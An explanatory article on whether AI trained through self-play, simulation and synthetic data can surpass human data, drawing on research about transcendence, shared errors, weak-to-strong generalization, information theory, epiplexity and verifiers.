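# Can AI trained on self-play, simulation and synthetic data go beyond human data, and which human biases come with it?

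## What are self-play, simulation and synthetic data?

Self-play, simulation and synthetic data are ways of training an artificial intelligence (AI) system on material generated by machines rather than written or recorded by people. In self-play, the system practises against copies of itself. In simulation, it acts inside a program that imitates part of the world. Synthetic data, the broadest term, covers any training material that comes from a program or a model. Go programs, robot controllers and the language models behind chatbots have all learned partly in these ways, and some of them now outperform every human at their tasks. It is harder to say in what respect they have surpassed people. The answer depends on distinctions that are easiest to see in a very small example.

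### Imitation and reinforcement

A programmer could collect ten thousand games of noughts and crosses between schoolchildren and train a neural network, which is a large adjustable formula, to predict the child's next move from each position. This is learning by imitation. The network would play roughly as the children do, and if most of them miss a certain trap, it would too.

The programmer could also discard the children's games, let the network play, and give it 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. After each game, a training procedure adjusts the network to make moves that came before a win more likely and moves that came before a loss less likely. This is reinforcement learning, which Silver and Sutton's April 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* defines as learning "to achieve a goal by trial and error". The points are the reward, a number that measures how well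 the learning agent did. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. On an empty board, the policy might be to take the centre with probability 0.6 and each of the four corners with probability 0.1.

Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s. Imitation adjusts the network to maximize the sum of log π(child's move | position) over all the recorded positions, so the top score goes to a network that reproduces the children's habits exactly, including their blunders. Reinforcement learning instead maximizes the average reward over games that the policy itself plays, and that formula contains no human moves.

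Chatbots usually get both kinds of training. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, describes a "pretraining" phase, in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text which words tend to follow which. He also describes a "post-training" phase, in which people often rate the model's answers, sometimes with just a thumbs up or thumbs down. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Given the words "The capital of France is", it will most likely continue with "Paris". Given a bare question, it may continue with a second question, because exam papers list one question after another.

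### Data that machines make

The noughts-and-crosses network needs an opponent. It soon stops learning from one that moves at random, and it learns little from an expert that wins every game at first. Self-play avoids both problems by using a copy or an earlier version of the network as the opponent, so the opponent improves as the network does. Copies can also act as partners in a cooperative game, or one copy of a model can write puzzles that another tries to solve.

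A simulator is a program that computes the consequences of an agent's actions. For noughts and crosses, a few lines of code can do this exactly. For a robot hand learning to lift a cup, the simulator must calculate how the cup slides and tips, and somebody has to supply a value for the friction between the hand's fingers and the cup.

A script that prints a million addition problems with their answers produces synthetic data. So does a language model that writes bedtime stories to train another model. The record of a self-play game is also synthetic data, so the terms "self-play" and "synthetic data" overlap.

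Distillation is training one model on another model's outputs. The model that produces the examples is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is called the student. For example, a large model might write out solutions to ten thousand algebra problems, and a small model might learn to reproduce them. Some of the solutions will be wrong. A verifier is anything that checks them, such as a program that multiplies 17 by 24 and accepts 408 but not 398, a proof checker, the rules of a game, or another model acting as judge. The finished file of solutions may look just like one that a schoolteacher wrote. Its provenance is the record of where it came from, including who or what made, filtered and checked it.

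### Where people come in

Even if the network learns noughts and crosses entirely by self-play and never sees a child's game, people still shape it. They invented the game and chose the reward, which Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, describes as something that "the person training the model establishes". The network will tend to play recklessly if the programmer scores a draw as badly as a loss, and timidly if a draw scores almost as highly as a win.

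The programmer also picks the tasks. If the network always moves first in training, it gets no practice at moving second. The programmer chooses the network's size and layout too, and a network that is too small will have gaps in its play however long it practises. Finally, a person decides when the results are good enough to end the training.

All of this holds for AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by self-play. Its successor, MuZero, started without even the rules of its games, as Kahn notes. But software written by people still enforced those rules, and MuZero had to learn their effects from what happened when it moved.

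### Three senses of "beyond" and four of "bias"

Claims that a system has gone beyond human data can mean quite different things:

1. The system performs a task better than the people who supplied the data. A contest can usually settle this.
2. The system holds knowledge that the data did not contain, such as a proof of a theorem that nobody had proved.
3. The system is free of human assumptions, in its goals and its picture of the world as well as in its examples.

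A system can satisfy one of these and fail another. A model that copies the majority verdict of ten doctors may diagnose better than any one of them without containing any medical fact that all ten lacked. A calculator that multiplies two forty-digit numbers nobody has multiplied before produces a fact that was in nobody's data, but few people would find this impressive.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from human games before it improved through self-play. Its 37th move in the second game of the match was so odd that the experts commenting were sure it was a mistake, Kahn recounts, but it turned out to be a key to the win. AlphaGo therefore has a good claim to have played better than the people it learned from and to have found something about Go that those experts did not know. It was never free of human assumptions, because it started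 from human games and played a game that people invented.

"Bias" is just as slippery. Four of its meanings matter here:

1. A skewed sample: the data over-represents some cases. A driving simulator with roads copied only from California contains very little snow.
2. A social stereotype: the data ties a group of people to a trait or a role, as when stories call every nurse "she" and every surgeon "he".
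3. A common reasoning error: a mistake that most people make in the same way, such as expecting tails because a fair coin has just landed heads five times.
4. A design assumption: a choice that people build into rules, rewards, tasks or a simulator, like the friction of the cup or the value of a draw.

The self-play network has no stereotypes about nurses because its data contains none, but it has every design assumption its programmer made. A language model's bedtime stories could carry all four kinds of bias. Different kinds also need different remedies. Adding data on snowy roads from Norway would help correct the skewed sample, but collecting more text from more people does little to correct the error about the coin if most of those people also expect tails.

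### The dispute

In their essay, Silver and Sutton argue that human data limits what AI can do, and that AI can exceed this limit by learning from experience, meaning data an agent generates by interacting with its environment. Silver led reinforcement learning at DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

Part of their argument is that most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system is already used up or soon will be, and that new theorems or technologies are not in human data anyway. They also say that progress from learning on human data alone is demonstrably slowing, but they give no figures.

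The argument about reward seems stronger. When a human expert rates an agent's action before anyone has seen its consequences, the agent cannot discover strategies that the expert undervalues. For example, Kahn points out that human raters might well have given AlphaGo's Move 37 a thumbs down. AlphaGo could learn to play such moves because its reward was the result of the game. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn ordinary tasks from "grounded rewards" too, meaning signals that come from the environment itself. A cooking assistant would learn from whether people enjoyed the cake, whereas today an expert might judge the recipe before anyone has baked it.

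They also argue that an agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago by God. People got past those ideas by making hypotheses and running experiments. An agent that cannot do the same will, they write, become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". This claim is about the third kind of bias, errors that a whole society shares, which more text from the same society seems unlikely to fix.

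Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking program. This is good evidence that a system can go beyond the knowledge in its human data, but weak evidence that it can learn independently of people, because it started from human proofs. Mathematics also suits this method unusually well, since a program can check every step. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents of this sort won at games but never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to the open-ended problems of real life.

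Grounded rewards are meant to close that gap, but someone has to choose the signal. The essay suggests that a health assistant could use resting heart rate, among other measures. A low resting heart rate often goes with fitness, but beta blockers lower it too. The essay proposes letting users correct the reward during training, so that a small amount of human data steers a large amount of autonomous learning, and acknowledges that this is not guaranteed to work. It also says that experience and human data "are not exact opposites", since a dog learns everything from experience, and much of that experience is of people. The essay therefore promises superhuman performance and new knowledge, but not really freedom from human assumptions.

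Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further, at least as its investors describe it. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* sums up the method as "No pre-training. No imitation", with an agent that learns from the consequences of its own actions "in a world built to teach it". Somebody has to build that world and decide what it should teach. Silver left DeepMind to start the company, which is based in London, and became a director in January 2026. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, and Kahn reports that this was the largest seed investment ever in Europe. The state-owned British Business Bank put in $20 million. The money shows what investors expect, but it is not evidence that they are right.

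Not everyone thinks such a radical break is necessary. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, believe language models can still go a long way. Silver and Sutton, who advocate learning from experience, also see limits to synthetic data. They expect a learner that keeps improving to outgrow any fixed method of generating it, and Sutton has since called synthetic data "a big mistake".

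Much of the doubt comes from the intuition that generated data can only recycle its source. A program with no outside input has only what it started with and some random numbers to work from. If a language model writes a thousand letters home from a soldier of 1916, a reader can't learn from them where any real regiment slept on a given night unless that was in the training text. By contrast, the chipmaker NVIDIA, which has invested in Ineffable, says that agents that learn by trial and error "can convert computation into new knowledge".

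Both sides can point to clear cases. Perfect play in noughts and crosses always ends in a draw. This follows from the rules, but a person could know the rules by heart and still not know it. A self-play program can discover it without human help. Much of the disagreement is about how many of the things people want to find out are like the draw, and how many are like the regiment.

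## Can a model that only imitates people outdo them?

A network that learns noughts and crosses only by copying schoolchildren can sometimes play better than they do, because it learns from many children who don't all make the same mistakes. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines its title as the case where a model trained to imitate a group of people earns a higher average reward than the best of them. The paper calls these people "experts", however weak they are.

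Suppose there are k experts, and f_i(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. Let R(f) be the average reward, over a set of test questions, for answering according to f. A model f̂ transcends its sources if

R(f̂) > max_i R(f_i).

This is the first sense of "beyond" (better performance).

### Temperature as a vote

Copying experts perfectly is not enough to outdo the best of them. If every expert is equally likely to have answered any question, a model that fits the data perfectly reproduces the average of the k experts' answer distributions, f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y | x). Drawing an answer from that average is like picking an expert at random and giving their answer. The model's expected reward is therefore the average of the experts' expected rewards, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

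A model that only imitates people can outdo them if its answers are drawn differently. Language models have a setting called the sampling temperature, τ. In its usual form, it raises the probability of each answer to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the likelier answers, and near zero the model almost always gives its most likely answer.

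Two chess players, Anna and Ben, might face a position with one good move and two bad ones. Each plays the good move 40% of the time, but Anna otherwise plays the first bad move and Ben the second. A model trained on both learns their average, which gives the good move a probability of 40% and each bad move 30%. At temperature τ = 1, the model plays the good move only as often as they do. At τ = 0.1 it does so about 90% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as τ approaches zero. A low temperature therefore acts like a vote, in which the answer with the most support across the group wins. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model outperforms every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures exactly when always choosing its most probable answer would outperform every expert.

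Even one expert can be enough if that expert's errors are random. Let f* be a perfect player and |Y| the number of possible answers. The noisy expert is

f_ρ(y | x) = ρ/|Y| + (1 − ρ) f*(y | x), with ρ between 0 and 1.

This player picks an answer at random with probability ρ and otherwise answers perfectly. A model trained on the player's answers outperforms the player at a low enough temperature. With 30 legal moves, one best move and ρ = 0.9, the best move has a probability of 0.13 and every other move has 0.03. A model that always picks the most probable move therefore plays perfectly, even though the player it learned from guesses nine times out of ten. But this depends on the guesses being spread evenly. If they all landed on one tempting bad move, the model would play that move every time.

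### Chess players below a cap

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models on transcripts of human games from the chess site Lichess. The models were given the moves and results as text, but never a board or the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. A rating estimates strength from results, and a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score roughly 95% against them. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three strengths.

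At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, though elsewhere the paper reports about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the voting explanation, because a weak player often plays sensibly until one blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

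Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its data was less varied. They think a player rated 1000 is like a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. Moves did vary less in the data with the higher caps, although the researchers could check this only in positions that came up often. With only three caps to compare, their explanation is little more than plausible. They also say that the effect removes errors and isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

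### Independent and shared errors

Suppose three people each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. If all three get the same 30% of questions wrong, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and adding more people who make the same errors doesn't improve it.

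People in real groups usually share some errors and make others independently. Suppose everyone gives the same wrong answer on 20% of the questions, and errs independently on 12.5% of the rest. Each person is still right 70% of the time, but no vote can be right more than 80% of the time.

| How the errors fall | One person | Majority of three | Majority of a very large crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 70% | 78.4% | nearly 100% |
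| Partly shared | 70% | 76.6% | 80% |
| All shared | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Voting can also lower accuracy. If 60% of people give the same wrong answer to a question and the rest are right, copying a random person gives the right answer 40% of the time, while a majority vote among many people almost never does. Repeatedly training new models on the results of such votes can make the wrong majority even larger.

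Chess seems to contain many errors of this sort. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a model that predicts which move a human player of a given rating will make. They collected more than a million positions in which its top prediction is a blunder for the weakest players and the best move for the strongest. They selected the positions for this contrast, so the number doesn't show how common such positions are. But if Maia-2 predicts well, the blunder is the weakest players' most popular choice in each position, and a vote among them would choose it.

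Maia-2 already had much of the information it needed to avoid the blunders. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only its final layer, its accuracy in these positions at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. But this correction was possible because Maia-2 had also learned from strong players who did not share the error, and because the retraining used the best moves as targets, which were identified independently of the vote.

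### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Voting is only one way for an imitator to outdo its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways, which they call skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. To test these, the researchers invented a world of about 25,000 fictional people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts, each with their own knowledge of this world, wrote paragraphs about it. The researchers then trained a language model on the paragraphs and asked it questions about the facts.

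Skill denoising is the voting effect, and it requires experts who cover the same topics and make independent mistakes. In the experiment, each expert knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0 but stayed close to the experts' 20% at temperature 1.

Skill selection requires people to write more about what they know. Imagine nine laypeople who share a misconception about the law and one lawyer who doesn't. If each writes one comment, 90% of the comments are wrong. If the lawyer writes 30 and the others still write one each, 30 of the 39 comments are right, and a model at low temperature will side with the lawyer. The proof that perfect copying can't transcend no longer applies, because it assumed that every expert was equally likely to answer every question. For two experts a and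 b, Abreu and colleagues show that transcendence at temperature 1 requires

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0,

where r_a(x) is expert a's expected reward on question x and g(a | x) is the probability that text on that question comes from a. Put simply, the better expert on a topic must tend to be the one who writes more about it.

In the selection experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but the model became almost perfect when there were enough experts who mostly stuck to their own topics. Abreu and colleagues present selection as an answer to misconceptions that non-experts share. But their simulated experts' false beliefs were random substitutions, so the experiment didn't test such shared misconceptions. The lawyer also has to write more than everyone else combined, which real lawyers may not do on a popular forum.

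Skill generalisation means combining what different people know. One expert may know who wrote a film, and another which award that writer won, but neither can say which award the film's writer won. The model needs enough worked examples of such combinations that learning the general rule is simpler than memorising every answer. After 80,000 examples, it correctly answered 34% of questions that no single expert could answer, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. It answered over 60% correctly when it could write down the intermediate step (here, the writer's name).

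Generalisation comes closest to the second sense of "beyond", because nobody in the data had the answer, though it depended on two facts that people did have. The experiment shows that a model can add to what people know. It doesn't show that a model can correct people's errors, because the experts in it made none.

### Strong students of weak teachers

A student model can also outdo a teacher by bringing knowledge of its own. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used this to study a future problem: how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. At OpenAI, they trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

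(student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model. Adding a training term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the share of the gap recovered ranged from almost nothing with the smallest teachers to over 40% when teacher and student were close in size. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the share was only about 10%.

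GPT-4 had already been trained on a vast amount of human text, and the weak labels mainly determined which of its existing abilities it used, so this result doesn't show that imitating people is enough to surpass them. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) mathematically derive a similar effect, in which the student learns the easy features of a task from the teacher and gets the hard ones from its own broader pretraining.

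The more telling experiments varied the kind of mistakes the teacher made while keeping their number fixed. When Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels, but it gained little when the mistakes came from a teacher it could imitate exactly. In the most extreme test, they wrote the weak teacher's answer into every question, which made copying it trivial. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. So a student can avoid learning errors that look like noise to it, but it tends to learn errors that follow a pattern it can pick up. Human misconceptions may well follow such a pattern, particularly for a model that has read a great deal about how people think.

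Later work supports this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues trained 12 teacher-student pairs of models on 15 tasks and found that students gained more when their mistakes overlapped less with the teacher's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after they allowed for the difference in accuracy. They also compared 130 language models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If that continues, a vote among strong models will remove fewer errors than you would expect from the number of models.

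*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger recovery, using a team of Claude agents to search for better training methods. With two small models and a dataset of chat preferences, the agents recovered 0.97 of the gap, compared with 0.23 for the best method that human researchers had tuned. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, it added only half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see a score computed from the correct labels, so the search used those labels even though the student did not train on them.

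That outside check matters because agreement can't reveal an error that everyone makes. Three thermometers that all read two degrees too high will show 20 in an 18-degree room, just as accurate ones would in a 20-degree room. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that for a simple class of learners, disagreements among teachers reveal how their errors differ but not the error they share. Even unlimited unlabelled data doesn't help, but a limited number of correct labels can.

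Imitation can therefore remove the mistakes people make independently, but not the ones they share. Even if other facts in the data contradict a shared mistake, a model trained only to match what people wrote scores better by repeating it.

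## How can a learner gain from data it made itself?

A learner that makes its own data doesn't have to match what people wrote, so it has no built-in reason to repeat their mistakes. But one objection is that generated data can only recycle its source, and information theory has an exact version of this claim.

### The data processing inequality

If the regiment of 1916 slept in one of eight equally likely villages, a historian could identify the village with three yes-or-no questions, so the historian's uncertainty is 3 bits. If an archive narrows the list to four villages, 2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the archive holds 1 bit of information about the village. This is written I(X; Y) = 1, where X is the village, Y is the archive, and I is the mutual information between them.

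Let Z be the thousand letters home, written by a language model trained on the archive. The letters depend on the village only through the archive, a relation that mathematicians write as X → Y → Z. The data processing inequality then guarantees that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

The thousand letters together contain at most 1 bit of information about the village, however vividly they describe it. The random numbers the model uses while writing don't add any, because they are unrelated to the regiment.

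The proof in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* takes only a few lines. It splits what Y and Z jointly reveal about X in two ways:

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z).

The term I(X; Z | Y) is the information about X that the letters add for somebody who already has the archive. It is zero because the letters came from the archive alone. The last term, I(X; Y | Z), can't be negative, so I(X; Y) is at least as large as I(X; Z).

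The condition that Z comes from Y alone matters because a second source can add information. If a clerk checks the letters against a second source, the regiment's war diary, and throws out those that name the wrong village, the remaining letters can hold all 3 bits.

So the inequality rules out new facts about the world. But it allows more than it may seem to, because it ignores how much computation a learner needs. The rules of noughts and crosses determine that perfect play ends in a draw, so in this sense anyone who knows the rules has no uncertainty about the result. A program that discovers the draw through self-play gains no information. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, notes in passing that processing can't create information but can make a computation tractable.

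Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, built a measure that takes this cost into account. Their example is an intercepted message in code. In the standard theory, the encrypted message and the plain text hold the same information about the enemy's plans, because an observer with unlimited computing power could turn one into the other. For a real observer, the encrypted message is close to useless. They define usable information as

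I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where V is the set of prediction methods that the observer can use. H_V(Y) is the lowest average prediction loss that any of these methods achieves on Y without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest loss after seeing it. Decryption raises the usable information in the message from roughly zero to something substantial. This doesn't refute the data processing inequality, which concerns a different quantity. But the usable kind is the one that matters to a learner with a finite budget.

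### Epiplexity

Usable information measures how well a limited observer can predict something, but not how much the observer had to learn to do so. To measure this, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposed epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data.

Their definition uses a two-part code. To send somebody a large file in as few bits as possible, you could first send a program that captures the file's patterns, and then send whatever details the program fails to predict. A longer program is worth sending only if it saves more bits in the second part than it costs in the first. Let X now stand for the dataset, P for a program that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, |P| for its length in bits, and 𝒫_T for all such programs that run within a time limit T. The best program is

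P* = argmin over P in 𝒫_T of { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] },

where E means the average over datasets of that kind. The two parts of the code then give two quantities:

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

S_T is the epiplexity. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to a learner with that much time.

A record of a million fair coin flips has an H_T of about a million bits, but its S_T is tiny, because the best program gives every flip a probability of one half. A million alternating zeros and ones score low on both. A library of novels should have a high S_T, since a long program that captures spelling, grammar and the habits of characters would shorten the encoding of the text by many times the program's own length.

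Random-looking data from a computer scores like the coin flips. A cryptographic random number generator stretches a short secret seed into a long sequence that no feasible computation can tell from chance. In the standard theory, the sequence holds no more information than the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, the sequence's time-bounded entropy is almost its full length and its epiplexity stays close to a small constant. Computation can therefore create apparent randomness from a short seed, but a learner gains almost nothing from the resulting data.

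Computation can also create structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. The models had to predict what a row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. They quickly learned all there was to learn under rule 15, made no progress under rule 30, and improved slowly throughout training under rule 54, where the measured epiplexity was high. Each rule is a table of eight entries, so the length of a program is a poor guide to how much a model can learn from its output.

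To estimate epiplexity, they add up how much worse the model did on each item when it first met it than the finished model does:

S ≈ Σ_i [log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i)],

where Z_i is the i-th training item, P_i is the model just before training on it and P_M is the finished model. On a graph, this is the area between the learning curve and its final level. The curve for noise is flat, and the curve for a trivial pattern drops at once, so both enclose little area. The estimate is a heuristic. A more rigorous method usually takes two to ten times as long, and on the data that the researchers tried, the two correlated well.

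### Where AlphaZero's knowledge came from

The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and AlphaZero's training procedure is also a short program, yet the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues ask where the information in those parameters came from, given that AlphaZero trained on no human games.

One traditional answer is that the learner gains hardly any information. Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and a short program can output a network trained through self-play if it runs for long enough. With unlimited time, nobody would need the network, because a short program could search every possible continuation to the end of the game and choose the best move. But the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the board. A player with a few seconds per move has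 to use space to store shortcuts, such as what a bishop is worth in a blocked position.

Similarly, everything in a printed table of logarithms follows from a short formula, but a navigator without a calculator would much rather have the table than the formula.

An experiment with rule 54 supports this account. Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted a distant row directly with models that first wrote out intermediate rows. With little compute, the direct approach gave the shorter two-part code, and its epiplexity grew as the model learned more of the patterns that drift and collide in the rows. Above a certain amount of compute, writing out the steps suddenly became better and the measured epiplexity fell sharply, probably because the model could now apply the simple rule repeatedly and no longer needed to know the more complicated patterns.

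Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, the researchers prove only that the epiplexity of some datasets grows at least logarithmically with their size, which they call a very modest amount. The larger values come from measurement rather than proof. AlphaZero's parameter count isn't a measurement of epiplexity, because a network can use its parameters inefficiently.

High epiplexity also doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will be useful for other tasks, as Finzi and colleagues stress. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) called the link to other tasks "largely untested" and tested it. They trained one model on each of five large text sources and found a correlation of 0.88 between a source's epiplexity and the model's average score on seven other tasks. With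 only five sources, this result is suggestive at best (p = 0.05).

They then trained a generator to write data that increased a learner's epiplexity. The learner did better on language-understanding tests than one trained on the output of an unimproved generator. The gains were small when they used epiplexity to choose among existing texts. A 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier selection method and 42.2% for no selection.

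### Posing a problem and solving it

Multiplying 83 by 97 takes a minute on paper and gives 8,051. Finding the factors from 8,051 alone takes longer, because someone trying the prime numbers in order would not succeed until the 23rd. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from their product in a practical amount of time.

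A program that can't factor can still write any number of factoring problems with correct answers, because it chooses the factors first and multiplies them. The solver has to work back from the product to the factors. This is the main reason a system can set itself problems that it can't yet solve.

Text can have the same asymmetry. Finzi and colleagues use AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a detective novel that names the murderer near the end. The novelist may have picked the murderer first and then planted the clues, but a model that predicts the name has to reason from the clues. So learning to predict text may require skills that nobody used to write it.

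One experiment tested the idea by training two sets of models on the same chess games. One set saw each game's moves followed by the final position, which can be worked out just by tracking the pieces. The other saw the final position first and then had to predict the moves that led to it. Given enough computing power, the second order produced higher epiplexity. After some further training, both sets were about equally good at chess puzzles, but the models trained on the second, harder order were clearly better at judging which side had the better position.

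*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models that train on problems they generate. One model proposes tasks, solves them and verifies the solutions. All three roles use the same trained parameters, so the loop creates no new information in the standard sense. But proposing and verifying are often much easier than solving, and the model can use these easier skills to improve at solving.

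The difficulty has to suit the solver, though. A solver learns nothing from tasks that are too easy, and the answers to tasks that are far too hard look like noise to it. For example, products of 300-digit primes would probably teach a network nothing about factoring. Keeping the difficulty right is hard in practice, and many such loops soon stop improving.

The asymmetry also varies by subject. Liu and colleagues think it is large in much of mathematics, very small in correcting grammar, and possibly reversed in healthcare. The reversal in healthcare seems plausible, since inventing a realistic patient with a known correct diagnosis takes a lot of medical knowledge.

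Another way to create a gap is to give the proposer something that the solver lacks. In *SCOPE* (2026), one copy of a model reads a document and writes a question about it, and another copy uses the document to write the marking scheme. The solver sees only the question and has to look for the answer. The requirement is that

I(G; d | q) > 0,

where G is the marking scheme, d the document and q the question. In other words, the document must tell the marker something that the question alone doesn't reveal. The data processing inequality poses no obstacle here, because the extra information comes from the document.

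### What a verifier adds

Unlike a vote, a verifier can catch an error that everyone makes, as long as it doesn't make the same error. If a whole class believes that 91 is prime, a program that multiplies 7 by 13 will still show that it isn't.

A verifier also lets a weak model learn from its rare successes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and makes 16 independent attempts. All of them fail with probability 0.9¹⁶ = 0.185, so the model finds at least one correct answer 81.5% of the time. The model cannot separate correct answers from wrong ones without a verifier, but a perfect verifier lets it discard the failures and train on the rest.

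This calculation depends heavily on the tries being independent. If a model instead averages 10% by always solving one problem in ten and never solving the others, 16 tries are no better than one.

Real verifiers make mistakes. Suppose that one accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are right and 900 are wrong, so the verifier accepts the 100 and another 45. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

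100 / (100 + 45) = 69%.

This is much better than 10%, but nearly a third of the new training data is wrong. That share grows on harder problems. If the model is right only 1% of the time, the same verifier passes about 10 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted answers are correct.

The effect of a second round depends on which wrong answers the verifier accepts. Suppose the model learns to reproduce the accepted answers, so it is now right 69% of the time, and its new answers are filtered again. If the verifier's mistakes are random, about 98% of the answers accepted in the second round are correct. If the verifier always accepts the same kinds of wrong answer, it accepts everything the model now writes, and the share stays at 69%. As with voting, repeating the process reduces random errors but not systematic ones. This difference also matters when models train on model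 output over many rounds.

A verifier that measures something in the world, such as a laboratory test of whether a drug kills a bacterium, adds information, so a model can learn facts from it that were in nobody's data. Checking an answer by multiplication adds no information in the standard sense, because anyone with enough time could do it.

### Pretraining without human data

Factoring and chess are narrow tasks. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested how well a learner trained only on self-play data can predict natural data, such as text and music. They started two neural networks from random settings. The generator writes small computer programs, and the learner tries to predict their output byte by byte.

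The programs are written in a variant of Brainfuck, a minimal language with eight instructions. The language can in principle express any computation, and in this version every string of instructions runs without an error. The program +[.++] sets a memory cell to 1, then repeatedly prints it and adds 2, so it prints 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. Programs can also read random bytes, so a single program can print many sequences.

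The researchers first thought of rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict. But a program can be as hard to predict as you like if it prints random bytes. They settled on a reward that favours output from which the learner is likely to learn:

r = |⟨∇L(y; θ_now), P ⊙ (θ_past − θ_now)⟩|.

L is the learner's prediction loss on the output y, and θ_now is its current parameters. The gradient ∇L measures how small changes in each parameter would affect the loss. θ_past is a copy of the parameters from halfway through the training so far, and P rescales each parameter as the training procedure does. Roughly, the reward is high if learning from y would change the parameters in the same kinds of ways as the learner's recent progress did. The reward is therefore low for output the learner already predicts well, because the gradient is near zero, and usually low for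 noise, because its gradient is large but doesn't usually line up with that progress.

Without training on any natural data, the learner got steadily better at predicting text, images, speech, melodies, DNA, computer code and formal mathematics as self-play continued. The loss followed a power law,

L(C) = E + A·C^(−b),

where C is the amount of computation, E is a floor that more computation doesn't remove, and A and b are constants. For web text, b was 0.123, so ten times the computation cut the removable part of the loss by about 25%. Cowsik and colleagues compare this with exponents of 0.048 to 0.099 from earlier work on models that did train on text. The comparison is only about the speed of improvement. A self-play learner can improve quickly and still be far worse than a model that has read some English, because its floor is higher.

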